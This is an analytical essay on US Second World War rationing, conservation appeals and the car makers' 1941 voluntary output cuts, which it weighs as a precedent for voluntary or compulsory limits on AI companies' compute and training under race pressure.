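# Wartime rationing and conservation as a precedent for restraint in AI computing and energy use

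## Wartime shortages and the case for restraint in AI

During the Second World War, the US government held down civilian use of rubber, petrol, food, metals and electricity. It began with appeals and voluntary agreements, then used the law to cap prices, ration scarce goods (through fixed entitlements, usually on coupons) and allocate materials to factories. Most of the people affected had the money to buy more than they got. The episode is therefore a natural precedent to consider when asking whether anyone can hold back the AI industry, whose members are racing one another.

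The 2026 calls for restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) were for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable without stopping development. A handful of companies compete to build the best models, and each expects to lose customers and revenue if it holds back while the others do not. This expected loss is called race pressure, and the hard problem is whether voluntary restraint, a limit that a firm accepts with no legal penalty for breaking it, can last under it. Much depends on whether the competitors share a government that could limit them all. American AI companies share one, which has chosen not to limit them, but no government has that power over both American and Chinese companies. The wartime home front resembles the competition among American AI companies, since the U.S. government had legal power over every American firm it restrained.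 It had no such power over German and Japanese factories and did not ask them to slow down.

### From rearmament to decontrol, 1940 to 1946

The controls grew out of rearmament. In May 1940, with France close to defeat, President Franklin Roosevelt revived an advisory commission on national defence from the First World War, and its divisions for industry, materials and prices became full agencies. The country was still at peace and divided over whether to prepare for war. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep conscripts in the army beyond their first year, according to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946.

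At first, civilian production rose alongside arms orders because defence spending stimulated it. During 1941 the two began to compete for the same metals. Car makers agreed to build fewer cars. On 9 October the government restricted nonessential building, and on 21 October it prohibited the use of copper in most civilian products. It also limited the output of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. In May, Congress had given the president the power to allocate scarce materials, so the government could issue binding orders more than a month before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

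Japan's entry into the war added a rubber crisis, because the United States had effectively no domestic source. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all the rubber-growing areas of South-East Asia. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, puts the loss at 97 per cent of American supply. The national stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), about ten months' use at the 1941 rate. Imports from 1942 through 1945 totalled only 583,053 long tons, and the stockpile had fallen to 93,650 by the end of 1944. Synthetic rubber eased the shortage but did not end it, because almost every product still had to include some natural rubber. Field, an economic historian, lays much of the blame on Jesse Jones, the head of federal lending, who doubted that the country needed a large reserve and waited for lower prices.

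Oil ran short on the East Coast because German submarines were sinking the tankers that brought it from Texas and Louisiana, where it was plentiful. In March 1942 an industry committee warned that, at the current rate, 125 of the coast's 320 tankers and 3,000 lives would be lost within the year, according to the war diary of the navy's Eastern Sea Frontier, the command that guarded those waters. Petrol rationing began on the East Coast in May. The government extended it to the whole country in December, largely to save tyres by reducing driving, according to the National Park Service's *Rationing of Non-Food Items on the World War II Home Front*.

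The War Production Board (WPB), which Roosevelt created on 16 January 1942, directed American industry and allocated materials. The Office of Price Administration (OPA), which began under a longer name in April 1941, set price ceilings and ran consumer rationing. Claims from the armed forces and the allies ranked first. The WPB and the authorities for food and petroleum then certified what was left for civilians, and the OPA rationed it. The OPA's *Rationing in World War II* (1946) reports that the agency did this through more than 5,600 local boards, on which over 100,000 volunteers were serving in June 1945 with the help of about 27,000 paid employees.

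The Office of War Information was responsible for persuading the public. Until the middle of 1942, several offices shared the job of explaining the war, and *Informing the Public*, another chapter of the official history, describes them as lacking sufficient powers and getting in each other's way. On 13 June 1942 Roosevelt created the new office and put Elmer Davis, a well-known radio news commentator, in charge. University Publications of America (1986), which issued a set of the office's records on microfilm, calls it the country's official propaganda agency.

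The main rationing programmes, with dates from the Office of Price Administration and the National Park Service, ran as follows.

| Good | Began | Ended | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | January 1942 | December 1945 | Loss of Asian rubber |
| Cars | February 1942 | October 1945 | Car factories switched to military work |
| Petrol | May 1942 (East Coast), December 1942 (nationwide) | August 1945 | Tanker sinkings, then the need to save tyres |
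| Stoves | December 1942 | August 1945 | Steel and factory capacity went to arms |
| Shoes | February 1943 | October 1945 | The forces needed leather and rubber soles |
| Meat, fats, cheese, tinned fish | March 1943 | November 1945 | Food for the armed forces |

The WPB closed in November 1945. Price control lasted longer and ended in a political fight. The OPA's powers lapsed in mid-1946, and President Harry Truman signed a revised law on 25 July, telling reporters that he did so reluctantly (Otago Daily Times, *Signed Reluctantly*, 1946). On 9 November he ended wage controls and all price controls except those on sugar and rice, but kept rent control. He argued that keeping the controls would do the economy more harm than good (Truman Library, 1946).

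### Compute and the companies that want it

Computing power plays a role in AI similar to that of copper and rubber in arms production. The industry calls it compute and usually counts it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Companies use it to train, test and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, which specialised chips adjust repeatedly during training until the model's output on huge quantities of text and other data comes close to what its makers want. Running the finished model takes chips too, because every reply to a user requires new arithmetic, and a model that works on a task for hours needs far more of it than one that answers a single question. The chips use electricity, which ends up as heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove that heat.

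Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). The worldwide figure is close to $1 trillion. By December 2025 OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips with a load of more than 200 megawatts. Sustained for a year, that load would amount to about 1.75 terawatt-hours, or 1 per cent of what all American data centres used in 2023.

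The same paper helps explain why a company finds it so hard to wait. Its financial model covers a 100-megawatt data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late costs the owner about $550 million, which is more than the owner would lose if the electricity price doubled. The loss comes partly from delayed revenue and partly from idle capital. A developer that trains its own models there also has less compute for research, so it falls behind on the tools and products that would have paid for the next generation of models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built the financial model mostly on public data and call its conclusions tentative, but a loss half that size would still be a strong reason to hurry.

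### Saving a resource and slowing a race

People who want limits on AI computing may have either of two aims. One is to save electricity or chips for households, factories or hospitals. The other is to slow the growth of AI capability, to give safety research, law and public understanding time to catch up. The same measure rarely achieves both. The aim of slowing capability growth concerns capabilities research, which is the work and compute that go into making models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or making models safer.

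Suppose a company has 200 megawatts of data centres and uses 120 to serve customers and 80 to train new models. If a utility cuts its supply by 20 megawatts, the company can take the whole cut from serving customers, which frees electricity for the public without slowing the AI race. If a regulator instead halves the power the company may use for training, the company can move the 40 megawatts released to serving customers. Capabilities research then slows, but no electricity is freed for anyone else. Better chips further weaken the link between saving electricity and slowing AI, since a chip that does twice the work per watt lets a company double its compute under an unchanged electricity limit.

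Wartime controls almost always pursued the first aim. When Roosevelt created the OPA's predecessor, his stated purposes were to prevent profiteering and to ensure an adequate supply and fair distribution of goods for civilian use (Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8734*). The closest wartime parallel to the second aim is nationwide petrol rationing. Officials could not easily track how many miles each motorist drove, so they limited fuel to reduce driving. A cap on training compute would similarly restrict an input that inspectors can count in order to restrain an outcome that is hard to measure. The purposes differ, however, because officials wanted fewer miles driven only to save rubber.

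### Restraint that served the race

The deeper difference is that civilians used less during the war so that arms production could go faster. The Office for Emergency Management's *War Against Waste*, a series of articles for newspapers, presented conservation and salvage as ways "to make more of our vital raw materials available for defense production". The same office's public booklet, *Conversion*, told readers that lives and the outcome of the war depended on how fast additional factories shifted to war work. The United States was in a race, and civilians gave things up to win it. Those who ask AI companies for restraint are asking the competitors themselves to slow down, which is like asking wartime aircraft makers to build fewer bombers.

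Wartime restraint and AI restraint differ in motive and compensation. A driver who gave up a Sunday outing could believe that the petrol or rubber saved would help a soldier. An AI company that gives up chip-hours appears to help its competitors. Even if it sincerely thinks the technology is dangerous, it would bear the losses from its restraint alone, while everyone would share the benefit of a slower race. A manufacturer who lost the civilian market could seek arms contracts, although small firms complained that large ones got most of them. An AI company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but they lose value as rivals release better ones.

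One can reply, with good reason, that compulsory limits work the same way whatever their purpose. An agency that limits copper has to know who holds how much, decide between rival claims and catch those who cheat, whether the copper goes into cartridges or stays in a warehouse. This is the main reason to study the wartime agencies in detail. The reply is much weaker for voluntary limits, which depend on motive. Even in 1941, when the motive was present, the government did not rely on goodwill to limit the use of copper.

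### The war as an argument for more building

The war comparison also appears on the other side of the debate. In *World War AI* (Epsilon Theory, 20 November 2025), an essay for investors, Ben Hunt predicts that technology companies, their financiers and sympathetic politicians will present the data-centre boom as a war effort against China and ask everybody else to make "necessary sacrifices". Hunt cites a tracking service that had just recorded a record level for the claim that America needs heavy AI spending to compete with China. The language of mobilisation is common. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves call the boom one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history and want democracies to stay ahead, though they ask for a shift in relative progress, not faster building overall.

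Hunt accepts the comparison of scale and treats it as a warning. The war cost the United States $296 billion, about $4 trillion in today's money, and Hunt expects American spending on AI and data centres to reach $4 trillion to $5 trillion over four years. Hunt puts this at about 15 per cent of GDP, but that compares four years of spending with one year of output. The annual share is 3 or 4 per cent, about a tenth of the 37 per cent that the war took in 1943. The claim that capital for AI crowds out borrowing by households and small firms may still be true, but the burden is far smaller than the wartime one.

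The argument about electricity is stronger. American data centres used 175 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the national total. Hunt starts from a JPMorgan forecast of 1,100 terawatt-hours for the world's data centres in 2028, assigns roughly 70 per cent of it to the United States and adds growth of 25 per cent a year. This gives 1,250 terawatt-hours in 2030, between 22 and 25 per cent of all American electricity, depending on how fast other demand grows. A lower forecast, slower growth or fewer American sites would reduce the figure a good deal. If it is roughly right, Hunt argues, the rest of the economy will face rationing, first by price and then by official allocation, as in the war. But a government that sees a shortage coming can allocate early, and wartime tyres did not follow Hunt's order. The government stopped their sale in December 1941 and rationed them from January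 1942, before the general ceiling on prices, which the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Price Administration* date to 28 April 1942.

Hunt proposes rationing electricity to data centres before their demand forces rationing on everyone else. Each state would limit them to 10 per cent of its generating capacity, with some allowance for companies that build their own power plants. Hunt believes that no state has reached the limit yet, but gives no state figures. Data centres could use well over 10 per cent of a state's electricity under this cap, because they draw power around the clock while most power plants run below full output. Hunt says the cap is meant to leave electricity for the rest of the economy, not to prevent the growth of AI. Companies could still make their models more capable by using more efficient chips or data centres abroad.

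## Posters, pledges and scrap drives

The American government usually asked for cooperation before compelling it. From the summer of 1941, officials appealed to people to drive less, eat less meat, avoid train travel, grow vegetables and hand over their old pots and tyres. People could legally ignore these appeals. Some appeals did far better than others, and the reasons matter for AI because a government that chooses not to use its power to limit companies can only appeal for restraint.

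### How a campaign was meant to work

The best-known poster from these campaigns, issued in 1943, shows a man in a hat driving an open car with the outline of Adolf Hitler beside him. The slogan is "When you ride alone you ride with Hitler!", followed by an invitation to join a car-sharing club. The message turned a small private saving into a matter of loyalty. The pressure came from other people, since any neighbour or workmate could see an empty passenger seat. Sharing a car was also easy, because the driver still got to work.

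Most campaigns needed a local organiser as well as posters. In Nebraska in 1942, Henry Doorly, publisher of the Omaha World-Herald, ran a drive for scrap metal. According to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, he needed a central place for deliveries, people to lend and drive trucks, and a way to keep volunteers interested after the novelty had gone. To keep them interested, the newspaper ran a daily scoreboard comparing how much each county had collected. Oregon's organisers also combined community spirit with fierce competition, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *It Is Astonishing the Amount of Waste Being Gathered Up*.

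Officials in Washington tried to manufacture this local touch. For the 1942 meat campaign, they sent newspapers a ready-made story about telling the family dog and cat that their meat must now come out of their owner's share. The copy in Florida Memory's *Share-the-Meat Program*, part of the state's online archive, begins with a suggestion to quote the chairman of the local nutrition committee.

### The motorists of 1941

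The East Coast received 95 per cent of its petroleum by tanker, and in the late spring of 1941 the Roosevelt administration lent a fifth of those tankers to Britain, according to American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas*. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior and the government's petroleum coordinator, wanted motorists to use a third less petrol. When warnings did not persuade them, he recommended that filling stations in the Atlantic states lock their pumps from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. *Time* magazine reported that most stations shut even though no law required it, but doubted that the curfew would save any petrol.

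The doubt was reasonable, because although Time soon called the curfew a moral success, Ickes indicated that the saving had fallen far short of a third. By late August the government had also ordered a 10 per cent cut in deliveries. Thomas Henry, president of the American Automobile Association, complained that the voluntary plan had never had a fair chance (*Gas shortage inquiry asked*, 1941). He argued that officials had imposed the curfew on 100,000 stations before the appeal to motorists could work, then cut deliveries before anyone had measured the curfew's effect. Motorists had also heard so many conflicting statements about reserves that they did not know what to believe.

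In September a Senate committee found that there was no oil shortage. Ickes replied that reserves were falling and kept the restrictions, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Oil Rationing to Stay* (1941). The public seems to have sided with the senators. Time wrote in 1942 that Americans had had a good laugh at Ickes because the pumps were always full.

The filling stations deserve more attention than the motorists because they were competing firms. A station that closed at seven risked losing its evening trade to one that stayed open, yet most of them closed. It probably helped that all the stations were to close at the same hour and that any passing driver could see which ones had not. Closing also lost them few sales, because most customers could fill up before seven, and a station with a limited supply would sell it in the daytime. But the curfew saved little petrol, because drivers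 could still buy it earlier in the day.

### Share the Meat

In the autumn of 1942, as the army and the allies took a growing share of the meat supply, the government asked each adult to eat no more than two and a half pounds of red meat a week. NCpedia's *Americans! Share the meat as a wartime necessity* calls this a "voluntary ration". Officials backed it by limiting what suppliers could ship to grocers and restaurants. New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, insisted that it was no great sacrifice, citing weekly allowances of 30 ounces in Britain and 5 in Germany, against 40 for an American adult. The city's Meatless Tuesday, which the NYC Municipal Archives describe as "compulsory voluntary", began at about the same time. A trade association promised only to recommend it to its 152 member diners.

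La Guardia had a point about the sacrifice. According to Department of Agriculture tables in *Supplement for 1961 to Consumption of Food in the United States, 1909-52* (1962), the average civilian ate 148 pounds of meat, poultry and fish in 1942, or a little over 2.8 pounds a week. That includes chicken and fish, which the campaign did not limit. Meeting the target therefore required little sacrifice from the average eater, and most of the burden fell on people who ate a lot of beef and pork.

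The National Archives, which holds one of the posters, calls the campaign for voluntary limits on meat a failure. Shops in many places could not get enough meat to sell each customer even two and a half pounds. Some cities faced a Christmas without meat, and shoppers in San Diego crossed into Mexico to find full shelves. People had rushed to buy meat after news that shortages were coming. An official who announces a shortage to encourage restraint also gives people a reason to buy immediately, and an appeal alone does not stop them.

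The consumption figures do not show how much the appeal achieved. Civilians ate 149 pounds of meat per person in 1941, 148 in 1942 and 156 in 1943, but the campaign covered only the last months of 1942. The more basic problem is that civilians were going to eat whatever meat reached the shops after the forces had taken theirs, so restraint could change only who got it. Without fixed entitlements, the meat that one family gave up went to shoppers who came early or were more determined.

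### Travel

Appeals against needless travel ran into a similar problem. The Office of Defense Transportation, which oversaw the railways in wartime, asked "Is your trip necessary?" on posters and in advertisements. Americans' rail travel still quadrupled, from roughly 24 billion passenger-miles in 1940 (one passenger-mile is one person carried one mile) to about 54 billion in 1942 and about 96 billion in 1944.

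Soldiers on orders or on leave account for a large part of the increase. Many civilians also switched from road to rail, because petrol rationing and worn tyres kept their cars at home and war wages gave families money for tickets. Traffic might have been higher still without the posters, but no one can know by how much, and a traveller who stayed at home mostly freed a seat for somebody else. The effect of the car-sharing poster is just as hard to assess, because by 1943 petrol rationing already gave drivers a strong reason to share.

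### How much food came from victory gardens

Victory gardens, the home vegetable plots that the government promoted during the war, have a much better reputation. In a 1943 pamphlet reproduced in the National Agricultural Library's *Victory Gardens*, the Department of Agriculture explained that civilians should rely less on tinned food because of shortages of labour, steel and tin. The Indiana University Libraries' *Victory Gardens* gives the official estimate of 21 million gardens in 1943, up from 5 or 6 million before the war. Purchases of pressure cookers for home canning rose from 66,000 in 1942 to 315,000 in 1943, according to *Victory Gardens* from ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina. The purchase figures are more convincing than the garden estimate, because people may overstate their gardening to a pollster.

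The usual claim is that the gardens supplied 40 per cent of the country's vegetables. It goes back to a Department of Agriculture figure of 42 per cent for 1943, which Roosevelt drew on in a radio talk, according to the National WWII Museum's *Victory Gardens*. Writers have since applied the claim to different quantities. ANCHOR gives 40 per cent as the share of fresh vegetables grown in the United States. The New York Times' *Victory Gardens Were More About Solidarity Than Survival* gives it as the share of fresh produce that Americans ate, which includes fruit. The Indiana account extends it to the whole war and warns that most such statistics are government estimates.

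Victory garden harvests were estimated rather than weighed. A North Dakota state committee worked out garden area from reports by county agents, mayors and city auditors, then multiplied it by an assumed yield of a quarter of a pound per square foot. The State Historical Society of North Dakota's *World War II Victory Garden* calls this yield very conservative. The national figures in the New York Times article, 15 billion pounds from seven million acres, imply only about a twentieth of a pound per square foot. At North Dakota's rate, the same acreage would have produced some 76 billion pounds, about twice the fresh produce Americans ate that year, judging by the article's own percentage. Either the acreage is far too high or most gardens yielded very little.

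Even if 40 per cent is about right, it does not measure what the campaign added. The USDA's tables for 1947 to 1949, after the campaign had ended and gardening had declined, show home gardens still supplying 82 pounds of vegetables a head, against about 101 pounds of fresh vegetables from commercial growers, a share of about 45 per cent. Some of those gardens were left over from the war, but many belonged to farm families who had always grown their own. The USDA's index of fresh vegetables eaten per civilian, which counts garden produce, was only about 6 per cent above its 1941 level in 1943 and 14 per cent above it in 1945. Gardens may also have replaced vegetables that the army bought, which the index would not show. The safest conclusion is that the campaign produced a great deal of gardening and a smaller, unknown amount of extra food.

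The historian Allan Winkler, quoted in the New York Times article, calls the gardens "more symbolism than reality" as a defence against hunger. *Productive plots*, a University of Delaware dissertation, accepts the 42 per cent figure but disputes the popular memory of the gardens as a grassroots movement. The gardeners' response was real on either view, and they had an incentive that the meat campaign lacked, because a family that dug up its lawn could eat what it grew.

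### Scrap

The salvage drives began in July 1941, when housewives gave up aluminium pots and pans for aircraft. Later drives collected tyres, paper, tin, silk stockings and kitchen fat, from which factories extracted glycerine for explosives. The aluminium drive was popular, but aircraft makers needed purer metal than old saucepans could provide, so most of the scrap was useful only in other products. In June 1942 Roosevelt asked the public to bring in old rubber, and filling stations paid a penny a pound for it. People handed over roughly 450,000 tons in less than four weeks, about two-thirds the weight of the national stockpile of new rubber at its peak. But factories could only turn it into reclaimed rubber, a weaker material that they mixed with new rubber to stretch the supply.

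The largest scrap drives were for steel. Doorly's drive in Nebraska gathered about 67,000 tons in three weeks, or about 100 pounds for every resident. Newspapers across the country copied it that autumn and collected around five million tons.

*Keep on Scrapping* (2007), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, examines how much difference the scrap drives made. Scrap was already a large, long-established business before the war. Steelmakers routinely filled about half of each furnace with it, some from their own offcuts and some from dealers who bought from farms, railways and demolition firms. Rockoff concluded that the drives added only modestly to what this trade would have collected anyway, and that their effect on morale may have been more important.

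The totals from a drive overstate how much scrap it added, because some of the metal would have reached the mills through a dealer anyway and some was only collected early. A plough melted in October 1942 was no longer there to collect in 1943. The government had also capped scrap prices, so the newspaper scoreboard helped bring out scrap that a higher price would normally have drawn from barns and yards. This was a worthwhile use of persuasion, but it achieved less than the photographs of mountains of metal suggest.

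### Lewin's experiments with kidneys and bread

None of these campaigns had a comparison group, but the psychologist Kurt Lewin supplied two in small experiments in Iowa, described in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943). Lewin reasoned that people eat most of what reaches the family table, so the person to persuade is whoever controls what gets there. He called this person the gatekeeper, and interviews with 107 housewives showed that it was almost always the wife.

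The main experiment concerned kidneys, brains and hearts, nutritious meats that many Americans found disgusting or thought fit only for the poor. The researchers used six Red Cross home-nursing classes in Cedar Rapids, two at each of three economic levels. Three classes heard a lecture of about half an hour that linked nutrition to the war, explained vitamins with charts, described ways to remove the smell and ended with printed recipes. The other three classes got the same recipes and much of the same information, but the expert spoke for only seven to ten minutes. For the rest of the time a discussion leader, Alex Bavelas, asked the women whether housewives like themselves could be persuaded to serve such food and drew out their objections, which the expert answered. At the end each woman decided whether to try one of the meats in the coming week. Interviewers visited every home seven days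 later.

| Outcome after seven days | Lecture (41 women) | Group decision (44 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Served at least one of the three meats | 10% | 52% |
| Served a meat she had never served before | 3% | 32% |
| Served one, among women who had never served any of the three | 0 of 11 | 4 of 14 |

Lewin argues that motivation leads to action only when it turns into a decision, because a decision commits a listener to one of the many options a lecture leaves open. The group then strengthens that commitment. The gap between the lecture and discussion groups is large, and it appeared at every economic level. But the experiment covered one week and one meal, with a skilled leader and fewer than ninety women. The discussion also ended with talk of how to find out whether the women had carried out their decisions, so they probably expected someone to check. The lecture classes had less reason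 to expect this, so some of the effect may come from the prospect of a visit.

The other experiment compared a group decision with a request. Researchers matched eight student dormitories in pairs and tried to get them to eat more wholewheat bread and less white. In each pair, one house discussed the change and set its own target, and the other received a letter asking it to reach the same target. The houses that chose targets of 66 and 90 per cent wholewheat met them, and their partners did not. In the houses that got the letter, students who liked wholewheat were keen for the group to succeed, and those who preferred white bread were not. In three of the four houses that set their own targets, a student's taste made almost no difference to how keen he was.

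The fourth house shows the limits of the method, because its narrow vote did worse than a polite letter. It adopted a target of 100 per cent by a small majority after what Lewin calls a rather bitter fight. More than half its members reacted unfavourably, and on average they judged that the group slightly wanted to fail.

Lewin and the anthropologist Margaret Mead advised the government that patriotism would not be enough to sell organ meats, according to the National Park Service. They recommended providing recipes and suggesting that people try the meat once a week for variety, and the trade began to call it "variety meat". Once rationing started, it also required far fewer points than steak. Lewin noticed in May 1943 that, partly for this reason, housewives who used to pass it by were buying it often.

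### Whether appeals could move an AI company

The wartime appeals worked best when they asked little of a household, such as a pan, an hour's digging or one supper of kidneys. Compute is an AI company's most valuable asset, and going without it for even a year is expensive. Public pressure might still win small concessions, such as a short delay or a modest cut in one training run. The example of the filling stations suggests that these would hardly change total use, because firms readily give up what they can spare.

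It also helped that wartime conservation was easy to check. Doorly could print a scoreboard because anyone could weigh a truckload of iron. Outsiders can photograph a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot see whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers. If a company published its chip-hours for capabilities research, readers would have to take its word. The AI industry's existing scoreboards rank models by ability, so they reward the opposite of restraint. Lewin's interviewers could ask a family what it had eaten that week, but checking a company's compute use would take an inspector with access to its records. A voluntary campaign has no power to send one.

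The largest difference is that an AI company that trains less loses ground to a rival that trains more. A motorist who stayed at home was not harmed when a stranger got the petrol, and a family that ate less beef was not competing with one that ate more. None of the wartime campaigns aimed at the public had to overcome this problem. The curfew and the diners' Meatless Tuesday came nearest because they asked firms for a sacrifice, but competitors were to make the same sacrifice at the same time.

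Lewin's work somewhat supports a more hopeful view. Few people control a company's compute, so there are few gatekeepers to persuade, and a decision they reached together in public might bind them more firmly than an open letter. The decision would have to be nearly unanimous, because a pact that several companies joined reluctantly could end up like the fourth dormitory, whose members half hoped to fail. Unlike the students, companies also have rivals that could profit from their restraint. Housewives could carry out their decisions at home, but executives have to answer to investors who took no part in the decision.

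Aiming the campaign at the public instead would not avoid the problem. If millions of people used chatbots less to save electricity, the companies would have idle chips that they could use for training. An appeal to users might therefore speed up capabilities research, unless lost revenue slowed it more. The warning from the meat shops also applies, since a company that hears limits are coming has good reason to buy chips and start its largest training runs early.

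### Persuasion as preparation for compulsion

Defenders of the campaigns can reply that their main purpose was to teach people that the shortage was real and that sharing was fair, rather than to save petrol or beef, and that the public therefore accepted binding rules when they came. The Share the Meat material supports this reading. The newspaper story about the dog and cat describes the two and a half pounds as applying "until rationing takes place", and a suggested editorial for Thanksgiving 1942, also in Florida Memory, presents the limit as a share that all Americans were accepting for the sake of the forces and the allies. A family that had spent the winter thinking in pounds per person was better prepared for a ration book in March. According to the Indiana account, the gardens would likewise have been useful to the war effort even if they had produced no extra food.

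The events of 1941 count against the theory that persuasion prepares the public for compulsion. Ickes's appeal left the public less willing to believe in an oil shortage, because the predicted shortage did not appear at the pumps. When officials announced petrol rationing the next spring, Time reported that "nobody jumped". Tyre rationing also counts against the theory. It began within a month of Pearl Harbor, without a long campaign beforehand, and Americans accepted it because they could see that Japan was cutting off the rubber. Persuasion probably did help compulsion when people already saw the cause and believed that the rule was coming, but it did little to create that belief.

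This makes the reply a weak defence of voluntary appeals to AI companies, at least for now. The danger from more capable models is closer to Ickes's oil shortage than to the loss of Malayan rubber, because many people have heard the warnings while the service they use improves every month. The American government also has not committed itself to binding limits that a campaign could prepare for. In these conditions, a voluntary effort can become a reason to delay limits. In the summer of 1941, Ickes said that the government wanted to give the voluntary petrol campaign "a fair trial", although rationing already looked likely. The motorists' association soon protested that the trial had not been fair, and coupons were not introduced until May 1942.

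## The car makers' voluntary cuts of 1941

In the spring of 1941 the government asked the car makers to cut their output by a fifth, and they agreed. Filling stations that closed early in the evening that year gave up only a few hours of business. The car companies competed fiercely with one another, and they used the same materials as arms factories. The table gives the industry's share of national consumption of these materials in 1939 and the amounts the cut was expected to release, both from Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* (April 1941).

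| Material | Car industry's share, 1939 | Expected release from a one-fifth cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 80% | 124,850 tons |
| Lead | 34.2% | 60,170 tons |
| Nickel | 23% | 5.3 million pounds |
| Steel | 18.1% | 1,380,000 tons |
| Copper | 13.7% | 29,040 tons |
| Tin | 11.4% | 2,640 tons |
| Aluminium | 9.7% | 5,500 tons |

The rubber alone would have equalled about a fifth of the national stockpile at its 1942 peak.

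### A cut from a record year

On 17 April 1941, William Knudsen announced that the car makers had agreed to build 20 per cent fewer vehicles in the model year beginning on 1 August. Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and the union leader Sidney Hillman jointly headed the Office of Production Management (OPM), the agency in charge of defence production. According to OPM minutes, the final allotment was 4,224,152 cars and trucks, compared with 5,289,972 the year before.

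The makers gave up less than these figures suggest. They measured the cut from their best year since 1929, and output had exceeded the new quota in only six years of the industry's history. The quota was about 6 per cent below the 4,480,000 vehicles built in calendar 1940. Time magazine thought the market was close to saturation anyway. The big companies would also owe 62 cents less tax for every dollar of profit they gave up, and General Motors had $725 million of defence contracts to make up for the lost car production.

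The agreement let the makers build as many cars as they liked until August, and they did. *1941 automobile industry* (2013), an online reprint of an account of the year, gives factory sales for calendar 1941 as 3,760,000 cars and 1,060,000 trucks, 8 per cent more than in 1940. Time's separate figure for 1940 is consistent with that increase. The total rose despite the promised restraint because a strong first half outweighed the cuts that followed.

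There is no known evidence that any company broke the April agreement, but compulsory quotas replaced it about three weeks after it took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have held through a whole model year. AI companies could easily make a pledge with the same weaknesses. If they promised to use a fifth less training compute than in a record year, starting some months later, they might still use more than they had the year before.

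### Knudsen, Henderson and the compulsory quotas

On 17 June Knudsen told the OPM's council that the 20 per cent cut was only an initial step and that he would review the whole policy on 1 August. He expected later cuts to grow with defence orders, so that workers could move from cars to arms without a spell of unemployment. He also said that the next cut could not be equal for every maker.

Leon Henderson, the price administrator, wanted to move faster. His agency, which later became the OPA, was then also responsible for civilian supply, and it disagreed with the OPM about where that responsibility ended. Henderson claimed that the OPM had authority only over direct military needs, while the OPM insisted that all orders to industry had to come from its own staff. The two sides agreed on a draft presidential order in late June, but Roosevelt did not sign it.

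On Sunday 20 July Henderson's office announced that car production would fall by half. Time put the new limit at about 2,400,000 cars and light trucks for the model year and described the announcement as the explosion of a long feud. Henderson had not consulted the OPM, whose staff were then meeting with managers and unions about a gradual reduction. Two days later the OPM's council complained that sudden, excessive cuts would cause financial hardship and unemployment.

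Henderson lost the argument over procedure but largely won the one over cars. In August Knudsen told 18 car makers that they had to cut output by an average of 26.5 per cent in the first four months of the model year and by 50 per cent over the full year, to 2,150,000 cars. According to Time, they had expected this. One of them then asked whether the government would guarantee the materials to build that many cars. With such a guarantee, the quota would have limited the output of a maker short of steel but also entitled it to the materials to reach that limit.

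On 28 August Roosevelt created a new board to settle competing claims on supplies and moved Henderson's civilian supply division into the OPM, with Henderson still running it. The president already had the power to allocate materials, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the delay. For much of the summer, two federal offices had disputed which of them could use that power.

### Reuther's plan for the idle machines

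Walter Reuther, a former Ford toolmaker who directed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, had already proposed a much more drastic change. In December 1940 the union's leaders sent Roosevelt his plan to build 500 fighter planes a day with the car factories' unused machines. Philip Murray, head of the union federation that included the car workers, said that the spare capacity amounted to about 4 million cars a year, according to the wire report *Serious Study*. In a radio talk that month, Reuther said that the industry worked at half its capacity over the year (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). The two claims are consistent, since the factories built about 4.5 million vehicles in 1940.

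*The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942, *Harper's Magazine*) describes the plan's three parts. The companies would skip their 1942 models, freeing 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make tools and dies for aircraft parts. They would pool their machines and workers like a single firm. Management, labour and government would run the pool together.

The companies said little in public at first, though Time reported that they had inspired hostile press stories and that Roosevelt had politely dismissed the plan. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that "Guns are not windshield wipers" and that tanks needed plants of their own. The aircraft makers' association multiplied the labour and floor space needed for a hand-built plane by 500 planes a day. The totals were enormous, but they left out the savings from mass production,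 which were the reason for using car factories.

Knudsen met Reuther on 1 March 1941 and argued that very few of the industry's machines could make parts for aircraft engines. Reuther suggested that they walk through a plant together to see which ones could. Knudsen replied that he had no authority to take him. They agreed instead that the union would study drawings of an engine, then gave contradictory accounts of who was supposed to supply the drawings. When Knudsen left the OPM ten months later, Reuther was still waiting for an invitation to see them.

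Clark thought the figure of 500 planes a day was ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills that aircraft required. That rate would mean about 150,000 planes a year, roughly thirty times the 5,000 combat planes that Senator Harry Byrd said the country had built in the year to October 1941. But Clark thought converting idle machines was a good idea, and he credited Reuther with giving the country a push it needed.

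The makers took on war work while keeping their car lines running. Ford started a huge bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, Chrysler built a tank arsenal for the government, and Hudson, a smaller maker, built a plant for naval guns. Of the three largest companies, only General Motors converted existing factories to any real extent, and it converted just a small part of them. In April 1941 its chairman, Alfred Sloan, announced that the company planned no new models for the 1943 season. Time magazine expected this to release 15 million hours of labour, but the change came a year later than Reuther's proposal and saved the company the cost of a redesign.

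### The halt and what followed

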